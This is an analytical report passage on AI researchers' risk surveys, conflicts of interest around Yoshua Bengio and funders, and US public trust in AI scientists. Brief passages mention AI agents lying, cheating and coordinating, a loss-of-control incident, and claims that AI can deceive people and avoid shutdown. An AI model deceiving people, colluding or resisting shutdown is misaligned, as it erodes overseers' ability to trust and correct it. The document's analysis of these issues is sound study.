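Other surveys use a much lower threshold for disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. The 272 experts surveyed gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The lower threshold helps explain why these results seem far more alarming than AI Impacts'.

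AI models now give the 10% figure too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to AI Impacts' general question. The paper warns that these answers probably echo published polls, so the models' agreement with the experts doesn't independently support the experts' estimates.

### An open question

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts' approach hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are, because it treats respondents as forecasters and asks for a probability of extinction. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which fund work on that risk, paid for the 2023 round. On the other hand, the paper's associate editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* was Virginia Dignum, who disagrees with Bengio about what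 the Hugging Face attack means.

The London team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

The figure for existential risk depends on how the team drew its categories. The team separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, and the true total is probably lower because the team could put one answer in as many as three categories. Worries about how people use AI would still be much more common, at nearly 25%.

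The two surveys are consistent. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents ranked the dangers in a similar order. In the 2024 round, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

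The median answer to AI Impacts' general question in 2024 was 10%, but the mean was 18.3%. The median is the middle answer, while the mean also depends on how high the highest answers are. For example, if five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 72%, the median is 5% and the mean is 18%. If the highest answer were 22% instead, the mean would fall to 8% and the median would stay the same.

The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is more useful to a government that wants to estimate expected harm but doesn't know which researchers are right, because it accounts for the possibility that the most worried are correct. But careless answers can distort the mean. A few eccentric answers can't fully explain the gap between the mean and the median here, since 26% of respondents gave a figure of at least 25%.

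Most respondents had mixed expectations. In 2023, 68% thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

### What the silent majority might think

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If a share *r* of those invited reply, and a share *p* of the respondents hold some view, then the share of everyone invited who hold it is between *rp*, if no nonrespondents hold it, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if they all do.

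In the 2024 round, *r* was about 0.10, and *p*, the share of respondents who gave a chance of at least 10%, was 0.51.

- Lower limit: 0.10 × 0.51 = 0.051, or about 5%
- Upper limit: 0.051 + 0.90 = 0.951, or about 95%

Without further assumptions, the survey cannot establish whether this view is rare or nearly universal among the people AI Impacts invited. The gap between the limits is always the share who didn't reply, 1 − *r*, so a larger sample narrows it only if a larger share of people reply. The London survey has the most responses of the four but the widest range, because only 3.7% of those invited answered the question about their greatest worry. The share who worry most about existential risk could be anything from 0.1% to 96%.

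Hardly anyone believes the extremes, because they require nonrespondents to think quite differently from respondents. A moderate difference is a more realistic worry. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't care about AI risk had not bothered to open the survey. If the view were half as common among nonrespondents as among respondents, the true share in 2024 would be about 28%, which is far below the 51% found among respondents but still a lot of researchers.

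Grace and colleagues found that paying people persuaded more of them to reply, which can narrow the range. They also revealed little about the subject in their invitations, to give people with strong views less reason to take part. Most groups replied at similar rates, and only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners are unlikely to have dominated the sample. Respondents may still hold different opinions from non-respondents who otherwise resemble them. A survey team could test this by pursuing a small random group of non-respondents until nearly all of them answered.

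### Do Hinton and LeCun speak for their field?

LeCun's view is in the minority among survey respondents. In 2023, 58% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Hinton is more worried than the typical respondent. His 10% estimate matches the 2024 median, but it was for everyone dying within ten years, whereas AI Impacts' general question had no time limit and included disempowerment.

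Like the academics who warn about AI risk, most AI researchers surveyed in 2024 (72%) wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But they were evenly split on how fast AI should advance. When AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. Bengio's and Hinton's calls for limits on AI development therefore may not reflect the views of most AI researchers.

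In 2023, 55% of the AI researchers surveyed thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Academics and company researchers

University researchers are not clearly more worried about AI than industry researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that industry researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. But the two groups differed little on whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work, with 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers in favour.

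Field separated AI safety researchers from both groups. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

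Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, and the safety researchers differed from both. This suggests that a researcher's speciality predicts their view of AI risk better than their employer does. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample contained at most about 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

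Agreement with a single statement is also weak evidence of a person's overall view. In Field's survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should consider them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

The people building the most capable models are largely missing from such comparisons. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample contained too few of them because their employers are publishing less at the conferences it draws on. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it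 found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented, so the interviews cannot replace a representative survey.

### Can machine-learning researchers predict the future?

Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe, and their beliefs about the future are not very consistent. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. Forecasts also depended on the form of the question. Respondents who named a year for a given probability expected machines to be able to do every task in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for set years expected it in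 34.

The forecasts also change quickly. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Researchers were right to revise their views after ChatGPT appeared, but a 13-year change in little over a year suggests that the earlier date was poorly founded. Some forecasts moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered the 2016 survey. Their date for a similar milestone had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

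Mathematics is an early test of the 2023 forecasts. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) notes the September 2026 announcement of an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow. If the solution is correct, the respondents were wrong by decades about a purely technical question close to their own field.

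Social outcomes should be even harder for AI researchers to predict, since they also depend on governments, markets and public opinion. A forecasting exercise for 2025 fits that expectation. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants were about right on AI test scores but underestimated companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. The exercise covered only one year, and its participants were not a sample of machine-learning researchers.

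Skill in machine learning doesn't guarantee knowledge of the arguments about risk either. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. The term is the technical name for Bengio's point that avoiding being switched off helps with almost any goal. The least worried respondents knew least about such ideas. Field thinks this lack of knowledge affects how they judge the risk, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

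Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology. That is reasonable for guesses about what AI models will be able to do in the next few years, but there is little evidence that it holds for guesses about whether societies will keep control of them.

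The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and later measures their accuracy, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr. Over time this should show who best judges the speed and economic effects of AI, but not whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, because Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to judging forecasts of rare events by track record still applies.

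## How independent academic experts are

In the surveys, university and company researchers held similar views on AI risk. Many professors have worked for large technology companies or received money from them, and others rely on donors who want governments to take catastrophic risk more seriously.

### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954 tobacco companies bought advertisements in over 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who safeguard public health. They also set up a research fund, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and paid for work on other suspected causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much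 of the science was sound, but the companies showed juries their list of grants as proof of social responsibility and used funding to find friendly witnesses.

To see how exposed AI researchers are to similar pressure, Abdalla and Abdalla read the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of 14 technology companies. When they also counted student funding, internships and jobs, 125 of 148 (84%) had some tie to these companies. They lacked information on over two fifths of the professors, so the share of all 267 with a tie could be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

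The count treats a summer internship 20 years ago like a current grant. It also covers only four rich universities, which Abdalla and Abdalla accept are not typical. They found no proof that technology companies set out to corrupt research, whereas lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over documents that revealed their intentions. They admit they chose tobacco partly because it disgusts people, a reaction that may make complacent colleagues think but isn't evidence about AI.

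Company money can also help research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a study in which industry-funded academics published more than others and felt able to examine newer and more interesting questions.

The comparison also implies that professors with company ties will play down AI's dangers. Hinton worked for Google for a decade and now warns of extinction, so a tie does not reliably predict what any one person will say, though ties might still affect what professors say on average. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as others to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. The counts of company ties in AI do not measure whether those ties have a similar effect.

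### Newer counts

Later studies give very different figures, mainly because they define a tie differently. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) covered professors who published at the 2022 meeting of the ACL, the main association for research on language processing. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers from that field. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), Gnewuch and Ruas used the acknowledgements in about 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences.

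| Study | What counts as a tie | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | A company grant, student funding or job at any time | 84% of professors with known histories |
| *The Elephant in the Room* | A company grant or award | 66% of professors with information online |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | At least one author with a company affiliation | 28% of papers, 2000–2024 |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Company funding that the paper acknowledges | 10% of papers, 2018–2022 |

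The lowest figure is probably too low, since authors may not acknowledge all their funding and the database did not cover NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Even so, Gnewuch and Ruas found that public and non-profit bodies funded 51% of the papers, about five times as many as companies did. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. However, company-funded papers had more influence, with 12% highly cited compared with 4% of those with other funding.

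Company funding also varies by region. *The Elephant in the Room* found that 72% of American professors and 69% of Chinese professors had received it, compared with 38% of European professors. That gap may close, because 65% of European students had already taken company money or done a company internship.

Readers often cannot see these ties. Bosten and Kleinberg note that ACL conferences do not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form. This would help only if authors used it honestly. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) estimates that authors with ten years of company support declared it in about 58% of the relevant papers, and that authors with a single year of support did so about as often.

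Disclosure is especially important when academics advise on policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a 2024 statement by a group that included Bommasani, later a lead writer of California's report. The statement called for more evidence before governments commit to strict rules, and it did not mention that some of its authors had industry ties. *Pitfalls* calls these ties "conveniently hidden", which is a guess about motive, but the complaint about disclosure is fair.

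None of these counts includes jobs that professors might want in future, and a professor who has never taken a company's money may still hesitate to offend a possible employer. A study of 42,000 AI researchers, summarised in Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026), found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. That gap is five times as large as it was in 2001.

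### Working for a university and a company at once

Some professors hold joint posts, dividing their time between a university and a company, and usually keep their tenure and students. The university gets someone it could not otherwise afford, and the company gets access to promising students.

Yann LeCun worked for Facebook, now Meta, for 12 years while remaining a professor at New York University. He joined the company in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory. His 2023 Senate testimony in favour of open models matched Meta's strategy. But that same year he also bet against the language models that Meta was building and releasing, which would not have helped the company's public relations.

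He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works. The company needs investors to believe that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. He now has a financial interest in that view, although he held it before he founded the company.

Joint posts can affect whole institutes. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the Vector Institute in Toronto got about a third of its money from industry, and its faculty included a Google vice president (presumably Hinton) and the heads of AI at other companies. They thought the institute had said little about the ethical problems its funders caused. They accepted that the funding might not be the reason, but found it hard to believe that the risk of losing so much money had no effect.

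### Donors who fear catastrophe

Philanthropists who worry about existential risk also fund academic work. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund AI Impacts' surveys, supported Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley from its launch. Bengio's LawZero started with $30 million. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero's backers include the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume* also lists the Gates Foundation.

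Critics suspect that such money influences the agenda. Donors could do this without changing anyone's mind, by picking scientists who already agree with them and paying for more staff, papers and conferences, so that the view looks more common among experts than it is. Tobacco companies found some of their friendly scientists by looking for people who already agreed with them.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University found that the UN panel's first report gave catastrophic risk far more attention than the harms of existing AI, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt the members' integrity, but want the panel to explain how it chose its topics.

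A donor who fears catastrophe doesn't obviously profit when others fear it too. Donor money helps explain why so many institutes study catastrophic risk, but it doesn't explain why Bengio believes in it, since he changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared, more than two years before LawZero existed. Donors haven't taken over the field either, if Bengio and his co-authors were right in 2024 that very little AI research concerns safety.

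Donors and companies are harder to separate than this debate assumes. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, so he has backed both a frontier developer and one of the industry's main academic critics. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A donor who has invested in a developer might want strict rules because he fears AI, or lenient ones because he owns part of the company, so nobody can tell from the grant alone which way it would push a scientist.

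### Models and computing power

A professor who takes no money from companies or donors may still need AI developers for computing power and access to models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, and few universities can pay for a useful share of it. The most capable models are also trade secrets. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore argue that academics who want to do critical work have to expose themselves to conflicts of interest unless the law forces companies to open their systems to outsiders.

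Governments have not solved this problem. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported in 2025 that the UK's institute had tested leading models without direct access to their weights or training data.

In the UK's Alignment Project, company resources reach academics through a public body. The UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers of the fund, which has grown to over £27 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that Amazon and Anthropic also supply computing power, and that the advisory board includes Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board.

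The selection process gives researchers' independence some protection. More than 800 applicants competed for funding from the UK AI Security Institute, which funded 60 of the final proposals after expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. But researchers with this independent government funding may still use Anthropic's computers to study the kind of model Anthropic sells.

LawZero avoids some of this dependence by training its system on open models. But Bengio thinks an AI that monitors other AIs must be at least as smart as they are. When he launched LawZero, he hoped a successful demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version on the scale of frontier models. He might therefore need help from the companies he criticises.

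Scientists who only write assessments depend on developers too. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warned against relying on companies to assess their own models, then based many of its claims about what AI can do on evidence from companies.

### Bengio's many roles

No scientist has advised more of the bodies in this field than Bengio. Besides testifying to the Senate and signing the main public warnings, he has held these positions:

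| Position | Who chose him | What it lets him do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chair, International AI Safety Report | UK government | Set the scope, choose writers and senior advisers |
| Chair of a working group, EU Code of Practice | EU AI Office | Write rules on technical safeguards |
| Member, EU scientific panel | European Commission | Vote on warnings about particular models |
| Co-chair, UN scientific panel | The panel's members | Lead its 40 experts |
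| Adviser, Alignment Project | UK government | Help guide the direction of research |
| Chair of advisers, Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canadian government | Advise a government safety body |
| Co-president, LawZero | Founded it himself | Build one kind of safe AI and raise money for it |

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a critical but careful essay, examines how some of Yoshua Bengio's roles fit together. In April 2025 the UK government announced a £720,000 contract for Bengio's institute, Mila, without inviting competitors. The first reason it gave was that he chaired the International AI Safety Report. Officials assessed possible conflicts of interest, but when a member of the House of Lords asked to see the assessment or a summary, the minister did not agree to publish either.

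LawZero later won up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project, which Bengio advises. The government told the Lords that the advisory board has no say in individual grants. It didn't answer a question about which interests the board's members had declared and whether anyone had stepped aside. Kahl, who does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing, complains that each office checks its own decision and may assume that somebody else has checked how the roles interact.

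The British grant is unlikely to sway Bengio, since it is worth less than 1% of the CAN$300 million that LawZero won from Canada and Germany. Germany's funding matters more to his independence, because Germany also helps to fund the UN panel he co-chairs.

His biggest stake is probably in an idea about how to train AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, a LawZero announcement from July 2026, argues that developers train models first to imitate people and then to win their approval, and that both steps can give a model goals nobody intended. LawZero proposes a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, so in theory it has no reason to manipulate anyone. If governments decide that current training methods are dangerous, they will have a reason to fund alternatives such as LawZero's.

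### Assessor and advocate

These roles came close together in autumn 2026. On 11 September Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, his own explanation of the summer's incidents. Canada and Germany announced LawZero's funding on 16 September. Five days later the UN panel released a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, emphasised the concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, which is also LawZero's diagnosis.

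In *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (8 October), Bengio (2026) asked staff at those companies to consider quitting. He wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more in funding, and that it and similar groups lacked time and people. A developer could reasonably object that Bengio was trying to recruit its employees while co-chairing a panel assessing its agents.

In the same article, Bengio wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, and it did not depend on payment from a company. He has since devoted himself to reducing the risks of AI, and attachment to that work could lead him to overstate them.

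There is also evidence that Bengio's views have not simply taken over the assessments. Writing in his own name, he says that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable and that AI development must slow down. But the UN brief does not predict a severe loss of control. It separates what the incident showed from what might happen later, and treats neglected cybersecurity as the default explanation. The panel also includes people with reasons to resist him. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* lists a research head at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft among the panel's members.

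But a chair can influence a text without getting everything he wants. The panel's press release also claimed that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a sweeping conclusion to draw mainly from one incident. Kahl reports that the UN checked members' interests before nominating them and arranged for them to step aside where necessary. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the panel had published none of the members' declarations of interests and had smoothed over disagreements, noting only that no member endorsed every point. Dignum, who co-wrote the complaint, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is hardly hostile to the idea of a panel.

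Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far Bengio's colleagues have restrained him. Publishing dissenting views and members' declarations, as the EU does for its own panel, would make it easier to find out. Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside. Kahl makes the more modest proposal that each institution consider an expert's other roles when those roles affect the job it is giving them. Bengio could continue his advocacy under either proposal, but he might lose some votes or chair positions.

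### When company leaders give the same warning

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Both men briefed the UN Security Council, and Yoshua Bengio wrote that their speeches were very similar to his own. In remarks quoted in the Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he treats the companies' alarm as confirming what people like him had long expected.

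Amodei went further on 30 November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei also asked for laws that would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models and let regulators block even their use inside a company. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

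AI company executives now warn about AI risk too, and they have more to lose by doing so than professors do. Professors are therefore no longer needed just to make the warning credible. The executives' agreement also makes it harder to dismiss academic warnings as a way to win grants.

Independence still matters for deciding what to do. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, while Bengio disputes that any one country or company has to win the race. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in an industry where American rivals are often only months apart, but a delay of that length also leaves Anthropic in the race. Someone without shares in a developer can more easily say that the delay is too short, that it is unnecessary, as a sceptic like Narayanan might, or that a company's proposed rules would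 mainly hurt its competitors.

Outsiders also have to check what companies report about themselves. In his essay, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems, but readers had to take his word for both. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders complained that people who dismiss fears about AI are asking Americans to rely on the "decency" and "honesty" of billionaires, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*.

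Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the same access that employees have. Tenured professors who know how to test models are obvious candidates, though many would have to declare a company grant or a former employer. They would also need funding from someone other than the developer and permission to publish their findings.

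## Whom the public and policymakers trust on AI

In surveys, Americans say they trust independent experts more than AI companies to make decisions about AI. But trust can mean several things. Someone may believe that a professor understands AI models, doubt that the professor is honest about their dangers, and want an elected government to make the decisions. Most surveys measure only one of these kinds of trust, which partly explains why their results differ.

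### University researchers as a source of guidance

AI researchers at universities rank first among the sources US adults trust for guidance on AI safety, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). International bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists follow, and one in five respondents trust nobody. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commissioned the survey, and the polling firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

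The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives a combined figure of 69% for university researchers, non-profit researchers and international bodies. Universities came first of the three, so their share must be at least a third of that, or 23%. AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower.

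FLI campaigns on this subject and published the results three days before its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Respondents also read in the survey's description of superhuman AI that many AI researchers expect it to follow quickly once AI matches human experts. This may have made researchers' opinions seem more important. The wording is more likely to have affected answers about superhuman AI than the ranking of professors above companies, since respondents in other surveys also ranked independent experts above companies.

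Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI. The 24% with the highest scores trusted university researchers most, although 26% of this group trusted nobody. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers and company staff about equally. The test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether people believed the warnings about AI. The results therefore don't establish that knowledge of AI leads people to trust university researchers.

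The ranking changed when respondents were asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then technology companies, which were not among the four most trusted sources of guidance. Respondents with the lowest test scores put companies first as decision-makers.

Universities did well in older surveys too. GovAI (2019) found that Americans trusted the US military and universities most to build AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which surveyed 2,000 people, found that 49% trusted the military, more than trusted scientific organisations or most technology companies. It also found that trust in these bodies did not predict support for developing AI.

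### Independent experts, companies and governments

The largest survey on the subject comes from an AI developer, Anthropic (2026). In an online poll in November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Independent experts came first with 43%, and AI companies came last with 15%.

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reported a very different result for companies. Fathom, which promotes independent bodies that would verify the safety of AI systems, surveyed 2,036 Americans from 28 August to 4 September 2025. It asked how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails".

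| Whom people trust | Anthropic: to make decisions | Fathom: to ensure guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent experts | 43% | 56% |
| AI companies | 15% | 50% |
| Federal government or its agencies | 20% | 42% |
| State government or its agencies | 19%, including local government | 44% |
| International bodies | 20% | Not listed |

Fathom concluded that Americans trust independent experts "far more" than government or industry. That exaggerates the gap with industry, which was six percentage points. Only 22% trusted experts "a lot", compared with 20% for companies.

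The two surveys measured different kinds of trust. A person might rely on a company to put safeguards on its own product without wanting it to decide the future of the technology. Fathom also counted everyone who trusted a group "some", which raises all its figures. But this cannot fully explain the 50% for companies, because Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also counted both "a lot" and "some" and found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Gallup asked about businesses in general, which people may trust less with AI than the companies that develop it.

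Anthropic had no obvious reason to make AI companies look untrustworthy, so its figure for trust in them is credible. But the preference for experts suits Anthropic's proposal for compulsory independent testing of frontier models, and Fathom's result suits its own proposals too. Neither survey specified who counts as independent. Fathom's option included experts "from groups representing the public interest", so respondents could have been thinking of a professor, a campaigner or an employee of a testing organisation such as METR. The results are therefore better evidence that people value independence than that they trust universities.

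People can also want a regulator they do not trust. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. People who hold both views may think that a poor regulator is better than none, or that a government can act on experts' advice.

### How people rate scientists who study AI

AI researchers can rank above companies in trust without being highly trusted. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025, PNAS Nexus) compares how Americans rate scientists in different fields. Its data come from a nationally representative panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The panel rated climate scientists in November 2023, and both AI scientists and scientists in general in February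 2024 and February 2025. Each of the four survey rounds, including one on science and media use in early 2023, had between 1,538 and 1,716 respondents.

The panel answered 13 questions, which the researchers grouped into five scales. Answers run from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always more favourable. Averaging the published scores for the questions in each scale gives these results:

| Scale | What the questions cover | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
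| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | Competence, trustworthiness, sharing the respondent's values | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Prudence | Avoiding unintended consequences, not cutting corners, not feeling superior | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Lack of bias | Unbiased conclusions in their field, overcoming human and political biases | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Self-correction | Catching mistakes, taking responsibility for them, preventing fraud | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
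| Benefit | Findings that help the country and people like the respondent | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

AI scientists have the lowest overall rating, but they score about the same as climate scientists on self-correction and benefit. Their lowest score is 2.33, for unintended consequences, which Walter and colleagues treat as the main reason for the difference between the fields. However, the gap in trustworthiness is about as large. AI scientists scored 2.97, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and 3.56 for scientists in general.

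Americans doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their competence. AI scientists scored 3.65 on competence, compared with 3.91 for scientists in general. In 2024 data from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of respondents agreed that AI scientists are competent, but only 28% agreed that they are trustworthy. Just 12% had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI scientists to act in the best interest of people like themselves, compared with 41% for medical scientists.

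These low ratings may not apply to professors. The 2024 survey asked about "scientists studying AI" and did not name an employer. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, which is not about AI, notes that Americans generally cannot name a living scientist. They know products such as ChatGPT, so when asked about AI scientists, many probably picture the people who build those products for companies. A question about unintended consequences can also lead people to think about what the products have done.

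AI scientists scored almost as well as other scientists on self-correction, which counts against this explanation. If respondents had been thinking of company staff, they might have given a low score, since companies can keep their mistakes secret. A survey could settle the matter by asking half its respondents about AI scientists at universities and the other half about those at companies.

The Annenberg data also suggest that a reputation for impartiality has limited effects. Walter and colleagues examined which ratings predicted support for federal research funding. Once they controlled for the other scales and political ideology, ratings of bias made no clear difference in any of the three fields. For AI, perceived benefit was the strongest predictor. However, people may care more about bias when deciding whether to believe a warning than when deciding whether research deserves money.

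### Differences between political parties

Americans are less politically divided over AI scientists than over other scientists. In the 2025 Annenberg data, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and, in 2023, 1.32 for climate scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* quotes Walter's conclusion that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

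*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, funded by the university and several foundations. Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but they saw similar risks in AI. Forty-nine per cent of Democrats and 47% of Republicans placed the risk to society in the top two of five categories. The gap was wider on federal funding for AI research, which 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported.

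Eom and colleagues also measured people's general respect for science, including whether they thought scientists should take part in public decisions. Among those with the most respect, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of those with the least. Similar shares of the two groups, 48% and 53%, saw a high risk to society. The people most inclined to listen to scientists are therefore also the most supportive of AI research, which may make them less receptive to a call to slow it down.

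In the same survey, respondents said on average that 57% of the future debate about AI policy should focus on science and 42% on the public's values. This is some evidence that Americans want scientists to inform decisions about AI but not make them alone.

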